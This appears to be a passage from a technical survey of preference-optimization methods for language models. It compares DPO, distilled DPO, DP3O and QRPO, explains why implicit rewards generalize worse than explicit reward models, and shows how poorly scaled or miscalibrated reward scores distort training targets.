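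Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, even if the evaluator knows the true reward. To tell the difference, a test must use responses from the trained policy and measure features other than the one being corrected. They surveyed 30 published bias remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to meet this standard. Fisch and colleagues meet the first requirement but not the second, because their oracle scored the policies' own summaries without measuring other features separately. A harmful new bias would still have lowered those scores, unless the oracle shared it.

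### What a separate reward model adds

d-DPO beat DPO even when it used only one reward model, trained on the same biased pairs, so that advantage must come from the training target rather than the ensemble. Several experiments suggest that a separate reward model scores unfamiliar responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward does.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, using models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, about what would be expected by chance. On other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by up to 7.

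The explicit reward model also gave better results in training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, labeling its new responses with either the explicit or the implicit reward model. The length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this comparison with their golden reward model as the judge. Offline DPO had an average win rate of 63.3%. Three rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 66.8% with implicit labels and 72.7% with explicit ones. About 6 of the 9.4 points gained with explicit labels therefore come from having a separate reward model, and the rest come from fresh responses.

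### Why implicit rewards generalize worse

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the difference to the way each kind of reward reads a response. An explicit reward model scores the network's hidden representation of the whole response, h. If training changes only the final layer, one step on a preference pair changes the score of a new response in proportion to

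```
h_new · (h_w − h_l)
```

Training a reward model on a preference pair raises its score for a new response if the network represents that response more like the preferred one than the rejected one, even if it shares no words with either. The implicit reward instead depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability leaves less for the others.

Suppose the possible answers to a question are "Yes", "No", "Sure" and "Nope", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and training prefers "Yes" to "No". A small step raises the logit (the unnormalized log-probability) of "Yes" by one unit and lowers that of "No" by one. Making the probabilities add up to one then subtracts 0.2 units from all four log-probabilities, so "Yes" ends up 0.8 higher, "No" 1.2 lower, and "Sure" and "Nope" each 0.2 lower. The implicit reward of "Sure" has fallen even though "Sure"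 means the same as "Yes", and the step hasn't taught the policy whether "Sure" is better than "Nope".

Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and fixed hidden representations, the implicit reward's accuracy on unseen tokens stays at 50% however long training lasts. They then trained all the parameters of four small models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement, using a handful of handwritten responses. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, while the implicit ones were about 2% accurate, far worse than guessing.

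The differences are smaller on real data, and they don't all favor explicit rewards. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, for six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
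| Math | Math | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | A different math benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Razin and colleagues found that, after training on chat, implicit rewards did 10 points better than explicit rewards on math and code, but they don't establish why. Lin and colleagues found that explicit rewards did better on nearly all new datasets, but those datasets covered chat, web questions and summaries, which are closer to the training data than math and code are. Distilling a chat reward model on math or code pairs could therefore produce worse targets than the policy's own implicit rewards.

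Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good responses without learning to write them. This is evidence against a popular alternative explanation, that the implicit model has a harder task because it must learn both. They used a graph problem whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model identified correct solutions with 99.3% accuracy, slightly above the explicit model's 98.0%, but never generated one. This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much a response's probability has changed relative to the reference policy, so a correct answer can become a thousand times more likely and still be far too rare to sample.

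Distillation changes the training target, but the policy's implicit reward is still computed from token probabilities, so a d-DPO policy may match the reward model on every training pair and still give the wrong reward to a paraphrase. Since d-DPO needs no labels, developers could score paraphrases with the reward model and add them to the training pairs to test whether training can remove this weakness.

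The policy may also be unable to represent the true rewards. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter, which limits its implicit rewards to roughly (a, −a, 0). If most of the data compare the first response with the third, DPO makes *a* positive and wrongly ranks the first response above the second. Squared-error distillation on the same pairs also makes *a* positive, even with perfect scores.

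### DP3O: mixing labels with distilled probabilities

Zhang and colleagues built their findings into an offline method, distilled preference probability policy optimization (DP3O). It trains a separate reward model on the preference pairs, converts each score gap into a probability, and mixes that probability with the original label:

```
L_DP3O = −t · log σ(βh) − (1 − t) · log σ(−βh),   where t = α + (1 − α) · σ(Δr)
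```

Here h and Δr are both the labeled winner's value minus the loser's. At α = 1 the loss is the DPO loss, and at α = 0 it is the KL loss of reward-aware preference optimization with η = 1. Any α below 1 gives a finite target if the score gap is finite.

With α = 0.5 and a score gap of 1, t is 0.87 and the target for βh is 1.86. If the reward model scores the labeled loser higher, with a gap of −1, the target is 0.55, so the policy still moves toward the labeled winner, but by less. Lowering α to 0.2 changes this second target to −0.34, so the policy moves toward the labeled loser instead.

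The table gives average win rates in percent, as judged by the golden reward model, and training times on the original labels. cDPO assumes that a constant 30% of labels are wrong.

| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| cDPO | 54.7 | 42.3 | 37.5 | 0.91 |
| d-DPO | 64.6 | 55.3 | 37.8 | 1.54 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
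| Iterative DPO, 3 rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

DP3O beat every offline method at each noise level. It took 42% less time than iterative DPO, but two thirds more than DPO. On the original labels, it closed only half of the gap between offline and iterative training, though Zhang and colleagues call its performance comparable to that of iterative DPO. An iterative version of DP3O scored 74.3%, higher than both DP3O and iterative DPO.

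Even the original labels are noisy. Zhang and colleagues sampled them from Bradley-Terry probabilities, so about 30% favor the response with the lower golden reward.

This noise may explain why distilled probabilities helped here but not in NVIDIA's experiment with a known judge, where the labels were noise-free. Zhang and colleagues prove that replacing labels with the true preference probabilities never increases the variance of the training loss, and that the benefit disappears when every preference is certain. Their error bound also includes a term proportional to (1 − α) times the reward model's error, so a bad reward model can cancel the gain.

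Soft labels alone don't account for the improvement. cDPO, which uses constant soft labels, did worse than DPO, and DP3O's win rate fell when a DPO-trained implicit reward supplied the probabilities instead of the explicit reward model. DP3O policies also predicted preferences more accurately than DPO policies, which suggests that they gain some of the reward model's higher accuracy.

In another test, a language model acted as the true judge, so the preferences no longer had to follow the Bradley-Terry model. The explicit reward model agreed with this judge on 82.4% of pairs and produced a policy that beat the starting model 77.1% of the time. A small model prompted to compare the responses agreed with the judge on only 52.2% of pairs, yet training on its probabilities alone produced a win rate of 70.4%. Agreement this close to chance shouldn't lead to such a high win rate unless the small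 model's preferences included some general bias, perhaps toward a certain style, that the judge also rewarded.

The gains on public benchmarks are modest. DP3O's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 17.6% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% for Llama-3-8B, about a point above the next-best method in each case. The paper reports a 2.5-point lead over the strongest baseline for Mistral, but that is the lead over DPO, and d-DPO was a stronger baseline at 16.6%. On MT-Bench, DP3O tied with DPO. DP3O had the best average over six knowledge and reasoning tests for both models, but its score on one of them, the knowledge test MMLU, was the lowest of any method for both models. Its grade-school math scores were also lower than the starting models', dropping from 28.1% to 23.5% for Mistral and from 46.3% to 43.3% for Llama.

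## What is lost when scores are poorly scaled

DP3O takes its targets from score gaps, so, like d-DPO and ODPO, it depends on the scale of the scores. A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still produce gaps ten times too large. In d-DPO the target for h is Δr/β, so an error in the size of the gap trains the policy toward the wrong value of h even when the order is right.

Scale errors take four forms. Suppose three responses to a prompt have true rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in Bradley-Terry units, where a gap of 1 means the higher-reward response is preferred 73% of the time. At β = 0.1, training should raise the log-probability of the best response relative to the middle one by 20 nats, and that of the middle one relative to the worst by 10 nats.

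| Fault | Scores | Best over middle (nats) | Middle over worst (nats) | Can one value of η repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 1, 0 | 20 | 10 | – |
| Constant added | 10, 8, 7 | 20 | 10 | No repair needed |
| Multiplier on every prompt | 30, 10, 0 | 200 | 100 | Yes |
| Multiplier on this prompt only | 30, 10, 0 | 200 | 100 | No, because correct gaps elsewhere would shrink |
| Saturated scale | 3.8, 2.5, 0 | 13 | 25 | No |

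A saturated scale flattens toward the top, so good responses get similar scores even when their quality differs. In this example, the flattening reverses which of the two preferences looks stronger. Changing η or β doesn't correct this, because it multiplies both targets by the same factor.

### A common multiplier acts like a change of β

A score gap of 5 at β = 0.1 requires a shift of 50 nats. If the reward model's scores were ten times smaller, the target would be 5 nats. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, recommend multiplying β by the same factor as the reward. This leaves the best policy unchanged under the squared error, but under the KL loss it does so only if the policy can meet every target, because larger numbers put more pairs on the flat part of the sigmoid.

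A value of β therefore means little without its reward model. In experiments by Matrenok and colleagues, training raised a Llama model's average score from about 0.15 to 0.20 under the reward model ArmoRM. In NVIDIA's experiment with a known judge, DPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score from 5.28 to 5.50. At β = 0.1, a score gap equal to the improvement would give a target of half a nat in the first case and 2.2 nats in the second. A two-point gap on a ten-point judge scale would give a target of 20 nats.

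Scores that are too large do more harm than scores that are too small. Viano and colleagues measure score quality by the mean squared difference between score gaps and true reward gaps. If every gap is c times its true size, that error is (c − 1)² times the error of a scorer that rates all responses equally. At c = 2, the scores are no better than equal ratings, and at c = 10 the error is 81 times as large, even though the ranking is perfect. Scores that are too small are never worse than equal ratings, so a developer who is unsure of the units should start with a small η.

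### How one outlying gap dominates

Suppose three pairs from different prompts all have a true gap of 1, but the third prompt's scores are ten times too large, so the reward model reports gaps of 1, 1 and 10. At the start of training, the slopes of the squared error are −2, −2 and −20. The third pair supplies 83% of the summed slope and 98% of the loss. Clipping the batch gradient doesn't correct this imbalance, because it shrinks all three contributions by the same factor.

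If the policy has to give all three pairs the same implicit reward gap, the squared error is lowest when that gap equals the average of the target margins, 4. This raises all three preferences from 73% to 98%. The table also shows what happens if the outlier has the wrong sign.

| Loss | Best shared βh for gaps of 1, 1 and 10 | Best shared βh for gaps of 1, 1 and −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 4.0 | −2.7 |
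| KL loss | 1.5 | −0.05 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| DPO | Infinite | 0.69 |

With the squared error, one bad gap outweighs two good ones, and the policy learns the wrong order for all three pairs. The KL loss, whose gradient is bounded, leaves the policy with almost no preference. IPO and DPO learn the right order because two of the three labels are correct, though DPO's gap still grows without bound when all the labels agree.

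### Accuracy benchmarks miss the fault

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly. Multiplying all scores by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, and so does any other increasing transformation, even a different one for every prompt. An accuracy benchmark therefore can't detect any of the four faults.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that margins can shrink while accuracy barely changes. The study trained 60 small reward models on about 100,000 preference pairs, using five loss functions and either hard labels or soft targets (such as a 90% preference). All 15 combinations of loss and soft targets came within one percentage point of the accuracy from hard labels, but their average margins on test pairs were 78% to 93% of the hard-label margins. With the Bradley-Terry loss, shuffling the same soft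 targets among similar pairs reduced the average margin from 90% to 82% of the hard-label margin.

A developer could easily correct for differences of this size by adjusting β. But the 60 models shared one architecture and one dataset, so unrelated reward models may differ much more.

If a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss is calibrated, each score gap corresponds to a preference probability. For example, among pairs with a gap of 1, people should choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single score has no such meaning, since adding a constant to every score changes no preference, and recommends a separate calibration step for uses that need probabilities. The arbitrary constant does not affect distillation, which uses only gaps, but the gaps can also be miscalibrated.

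Scores can be poorly scaled when the training data contains no disagreement. UltraFeedback always labels the response with the higher grade as preferred, so the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the score gaps grow, just as it does in DPO. The size of the gaps then depends on regularization and on when training stops.

Even a calibrated gap measures how much people agree on which response is better, not how much the difference matters. The gap is large if everyone notices a misplaced comma, but zero if people split evenly over whether some medical advice is dangerous.

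### What calibration studies have found

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted each model's four scores into probabilities, sorted the predictions into ten bins and compared the average predicted probability in each bin with the share of predictions that were right. The average difference across bins is the expected calibration error.

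Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate. The relationship was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for math and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that because one small mistake makes a whole math answer wrong, a reward model's confidence is a weaker indicator of whether the answer is correct. They leave open how calibration affects fine-tuning.

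Their appendix calculates the probabilities by dividing each raw score by the sum of the four. Bradley-Terry scores are logarithms, so the correct formula exponentiates them first. For scores of 3, 1, 1 and 1, the formula as written gives the best response a probability of 0.50, but adding 10 to every score lowers this to 0.28. The correct probability is 0.71 in both cases. If the experiments used the written formula, their results partly reflect an additive constant in the scores that has no effect on preferences.

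A reward model can have a low calibration error even when its score gaps are poorly scaled. *WildReward* (2026) measures calibration error after Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset to turn score gaps into probabilities. The remaining error shows whether the gaps carry information about confidence, but not what their original scale was. The fitted slope is more useful for distillation because it is the η that would convert the gaps to Bradley-Terry units. If people choose the higher-scoring response in 73% of pairs with a gap of 5, and the offset is zero, the slope is 0.2. Rescaling then lowers the target at β = 0.1 from 50 nats to 10.

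Miscalibration also varies between prompts. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly finished solution will succeed. These models overestimated that chance, especially when weaker language models wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Because a probability can't exceed 1, overestimation raises the scores of poor solutions more than those of good ones and shrinks the gaps between them. Fine-tuning for calibration removed most of the bias. The Qwen reward model was poorly calibrated at first but ended up better calibrated than the two alternatives.

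*RewardVerse* (2026) compares six video reward models with human ratings. Two gave mostly low scores, two gave many scores near the top, and one clustered its scores on a few narrow peaks. The sixth spread its scores broadly, but its distribution still differed from the human one. A scorer prompted with a written rubric rated videos 0.77 points too high on average and 1.68 points too high on pacing. A constant shift cancels when one score is subtracted from another, unless a score reaches the end of the scale. On a five-point scale, a scorer that adds 1.68 gives a 5 to every video that deserves more than about 3.3, so the score differences among those videos disappear.

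*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) proposes the Pearson distance correlation, which measures only how well a model captures the size of reward gaps. It compares the absolute gaps the model predicts with the true ones. It is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if the model has learned nothing about their size, however well it ranks the pairs. Multiplying all the predicted gaps by the same factor doesn't change the correlation, so it can detect an uneven or curved scale but not one that is uniformly too large or too small, which calibration error does detect. Computing it exactly requires the true rewards, which are available only in synthetic experiments.

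### Grades from a judge model

Many developers skip reward-model training and ask a general language model for a grade from 1 to 10. These grades are ordinal, so a 9 is better than an 8, but the difference in quality between them may not equal the difference between a 4 and a 5. Subtracting one grade from another treats those differences as equal.

The grades are also coarse. Suppose a judge's impressions of three responses are 7.4, 7.6 and 8.4, which it rounds to 7, 8 and 8. The first two responses differed by only 0.2 but are now a point apart, while the second and third differed by 0.8 and now tie. At β = 0.1, d-DPO shifts the odds between the first two by a factor of about 22,000 and leaves the odds between the second and third unchanged. Ties are common in practice, with 17% equal scores in UltraFeedback.

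Averaging several gradings of each response gives finer scores, at a proportional cost, but it doesn't make the steps equal.

### Units decide which ensemble member wins

e-DPO, the ensemble loss from Fisch and colleagues, starts by following the reward model with the smallest score gaps. When the reward models' scales don't match, the units of the scores can determine which model it follows.

Suppose one reward model correctly scores y_1 two points above y_2, and another wrongly scores it one point below. The initial squared errors are 4 and 1, so e-DPO follows the wrong model to a target of −10 nats at β = 0.1. Multiplying the second model's scores by ten changes none of its preferences, but the errors become 4 and 100, so e-DPO follows the correct model to +20 nats instead.

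Averaging the scores has the opposite weakness, because the member with the widest scale dominates. The mean gap is 0.5 in the original units, which correctly favors y_1, but −4 after the multiplication, which favors y_2. In both cases, the exact max-min answer is to stay at the reference policy if that policy makes the two responses equally likely.

The five reward models that Fisch and colleagues used came from the same base model, so their scales were probably similar. A developer who combines public reward models from different sources can't assume that their scales are similar.

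Giving every member the same average squared gap would remove the accidental advantage. But all the members would then start with the same error, so e-DPO would also lose the caution it gets from reward models whose gaps are small because of real uncertainty.

Calibrating each member against human labels preserves this caution but can make it excessive. The fitted slope for a useless reward model is close to zero, so its gaps nearly vanish and the policy stays close to the reference. One useless member could then prevent the policy from learning from all the others, so developers should remove such members first.

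### Tuning η and standardizing scores

Tuning η is the simplest fix. It takes a few extra training runs, or only some human labels if the developer fits the slope directly, and it fully corrects a scaling error that is the same for every score. But η also determines how far the policy moves, so the value with the best benchmark results may not be the calibrated one.

Standardizing scores within each prompt, as value-based calibration does, removes any multiplier on them, even one that differs between prompts, but it also inflates trivial gaps. With eight evenly spaced scores, the best and worst are always 3.06 standard deviations apart. At β = 0.1, the target for that pair is 31 nats whether the scores run from 2 to 9 or from 7.00 to 7.07.

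Adding a constant to the standard deviation limits the inflation. With a constant of 0.5, the two targets become 25 nats and 1.3 nats. But the constant is in reward units, so the developer still has to know the reward scale to choose it.

Standardizing scores within each prompt is pointless when there are only two responses. The standard deviation of two scores is half their difference, so every standardized gap equals 2. d-DPO then becomes IPO with a larger constant target, and the reward model determines only which response is preferred.

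Sun and colleagues liken the softmax in their multi-response KL loss to this kind of normalization. The softmax keeps the gradients bounded, but doubling every score still sharpens the target distribution, so η matters as much as before.

### Bending the scale

Developers can also compress large gaps with a logarithm or a sigmoid. In ODPO's ablation, log scaling did better than raw gaps. It also turns a multiplier shared by all gaps into a constant added to every offset. The plain logarithm would not suit a squared-error target because it is negative for gaps below 1, which would train the policy to prefer the losing response.

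Using log(1 + Δr) avoids negative targets but makes the targets inconsistent. If y_3 scores 1 higher than y_2, and y_2 scores 1 higher than y_1, the two transformed gaps are 0.69 each and add up to 1.39, but the direct gap of 2 between y_3 and y_1 becomes 1.10. Raw gaps always add up, which was one of their advantages over IPO's constant target. The KL loss keeps this advantage because it applies the same sigmoid to both sides. Its target is still ηΔr, so the loss limits an outlier's influence but doesn't correct its size.

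Transforming each score before subtraction keeps the gaps consistent, but then adding a constant to every score changes the gaps. A sigmoid turns scores of 1 and 0 into a gap of 0.23, but adding 6 to both scores shrinks the gap to 0.0016. To avoid this, the transformation has to compare each score with other scores for the same prompt.

Kaufmann and colleagues apply a similar idea when training the reward model. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so annotators' response times can indicate how strong a preference is. But some annotators are faster than others, so the method ranks preferences by strength only within groups, such as one annotator's answers, and each group can have its own scale. On synthetic data, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% as many comparisons.

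### Rewards as quantiles

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) replaces each score with a win probability. This is the share of responses, sampled from the reference policy for the same prompt, that the scored response beats, with a tie counted as half a win. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves this calibrated reward unchanged, so it removes all four scale faults. "Calibrated" here means only that the reward is measured against the reference policy's responses, so the probabilities needn't match human choices.

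InfAlign then transforms the calibrated reward to suit how people will use the model. Using the calibrated reward unchanged gives the objective behind IPO, which maximizes the win rate minus a KL penalty. Taking its logarithm gives an objective for imitating best-of-n sampling. Balashankar and colleagues optimize the transformed reward with reinforcement learning and report win rates 3% to 8% higher than other methods when the model is used with best-of-n sampling or must withstand repeated jailbreak attempts. Calibration alone matched the best existing methods on ordinary win rates and beat them on dialogue tasks.

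Quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), from Matrenok and colleagues, brings quantiles to offline training and uses them to solve a second problem. DPO and d-DPO need pairs because the partition function Z(x) cancels only in a difference. But Z(x) depends only on how the rewards are distributed under the reference policy:

```
Z(x) = E[ exp( r(x, y)/β ) ],   with y drawn from π_ref
```

Estimating this average from samples is hopeless for ordinary scores, because a few rare, very high rewards dominate it. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. Quantiles, however, are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the average has an exact value:

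```
Z_q = β( e^(1/β) − 1 )
```

QRPO can therefore train on single responses:

1. For each prompt, sample a few responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Give each training response a quantile q, the share of those reference responses that score no higher.
3. Train the policy to minimize

```
L_QRPO = ( q − β log Z_q − β log[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ] )²
```

At β = 0.1, β log Z_q is about 0.77, so responses above the 77th percentile should become more likely and the rest less likely.

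| Quantile q | Target for log[π/π_ref] (nats) | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.3 | 10 times as likely |
| 0.77 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | −2.7 | 15 times less likely |
| 0 | −7.7 | 2,200 times less likely |

Because each response has its own target, the loss is no longer zero when both responses in a pair become equally unlikely. Matrenok and colleagues tested this on a preference dataset in which the average quantile was 0.91 for preferred responses and 0.45 for dispreferred ones. At β = 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely after a brief dip and the dispreferred ones became less likely, consistent with the targets. At β = 0.01 and below, both became less likely. This also matches the targets, because the quantile above which a response should become more likely rises to 0.95.

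### QRPO's results

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods and selected the best by validation results. ArmoRM supplied the scores for QRPO and REBEL and determined the winners for DPO and SimPO. REBEL amounts to d-DPO in this setup. The chat rows give length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The last row gives the average percentage of tests passed on LeetCode problems, where the pass rate itself was the reward.

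| Model and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7 | 49.2 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4 | 47.0 | 39.5 | 49.8 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 | 38.8 |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2 | 22.3 | 26.1 | 32.7 |

QRPO was best or tied for best in every row. REBEL, which used the raw score gaps, did worse than DPO in four of the five rows, so discarding the size of the gap was usually better than regressing onto it. The reward's units alone can't explain this, since REBEL also trailed DPO on LeetCode, where the reward is the fraction of tests passed.

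QRPO differs from REBEL both in using quantiles and in training on single responses, so the comparison doesn't show that fixing the scale produced QRPO's gains. Regressing pairs onto the difference between their quantiles would separate the two changes.

Training for QRPO's best chat models also made little use of fine differences in quality. Matrenok and colleagues sampled three reference responses per prompt on UltraFeedback and one on Magpie-Air, where every quantile was therefore either 0 or 1. More reference responses helped when the training responses came from the reference policy itself. One to three were enough when a stronger model wrote the training responses, because most of these outscored nearly everything the reference policy produced.

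Quantiles also did not remove the need to tune β. Matrenok and colleagues got their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where a response with a quantile of 0 has a target of about −3,300 nats. No practical training run would reach that target, so the learning rate and the number of steps determined how far the policy moved. They found that at such low values of β, results improved rapidly and then degraded sharply, and they consider these values unsuitable for large training pipelines. They recommend several rounds with a larger β instead.

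In a test with Llama on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO policies favored longer answers, while QRPO and REBEL policies did not. QRPO may still favor longer answers on UltraFeedback. Its win rate there fell from 65.6% to 49.8% after the length correction, which suggests that its answers were much longer.

### What quantiles discard

A quantile records how many responses are worse, but not how much worse they are. Even if the reference policy's answers to a trivia question are all about equally good, the best and worst get targets 10 nats apart at β = 0.1. Per-prompt standardization also inflates trivial gaps.

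Rare but dangerous responses cause the opposite problem. Suppose 1% of the responses to a prompt are dangerous and the next 1% are merely dull. Their quantiles differ by about 0.01, so their targets differ by only 0.1 nats. QRPO makes both about 2,000 times less likely, whereas a well-scaled reward would reduce the probability of the dangerous ones much further.

QRPO lets developers apply a further function to the quantile, and each such function has its own exact partition function. It can, for example, give the rewards a bell-shaped distribution or stretch the bottom of the scale. But the same function applies to every prompt, so it can't recover which prompts had large differences in quality and which had small ones. Matrenok and colleagues tried a logarithm in preliminary experiments, and it slightly reduced performance.

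Ties also need care. If a judge gives every reference response an 8, a training response that also gets an 8 has a quantile of 1 under QRPO's definition. The target is then to make every response with an 8 ten times as likely, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to one. InfAlign counts ties as half, which gives a quantile of 0.5 instead. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate partition function for rewards with few possible values. However, they treat the LeetCode pass rate as continuous, even though every reference solution to a hard problem may fail all the tests.

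Quantiles also become less informative as the policy improves. Once nearly all of its responses score higher than the reference policy's, their quantiles are all close to 1. Updating the reference policy between rounds restores the differences between quantiles, but requires sampling and scoring new responses.

### When binary labels are the safer choice

A binary label taken from two scores changes only if their order changes. Labels are therefore safer than margins when a developer knows that a reward model ranks responses well but has no evidence that the sizes of its score differences are meaningful. This is the case for most public reward models, because their benchmarks report ranking accuracy.

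When scores for different prompts come from different sources, such as a test suite for code and a judge model for essays, a one-point gap has no common meaning. Two responses per prompt provide too little data to standardize it. Single grades from a judge model also make the gaps less reliable, because rounding creates many of the small ones.

Score gaps also add less when the labels are clean. In the offline runs of NVIDIA's experiment with a known judge, SimPO, which uses only the labels, won 71.6% of chat comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter model. Neither the KL loss nor the squared error did better, although both used exact scores from the judge.

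Training on preference labels alone has its own risks. DPO can widen the implicit reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses without limit, and it pushes hard even on pairs that are nearly tied. IPO's constant target addresses only the first problem. A developer who wants some of the information in the scores without relying on their units can discard the pairs with the closest scores. Methods with a trust parameter, such as RDPO, can also give the score gaps a small weight.

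Before giving the gaps more weight, developers can group a few thousand held-out human comparisons by score gap and check, for each type of prompt, how often people chose the higher-scoring response in each group. If that share rises along the same sigmoid curve for every prompt type, a single η will put the gaps into the right units. If the curves differ, a separate η for each type may work. If the share barely rises with the gap, the scores contain little usable information about preference strength, and the labels are the better target.
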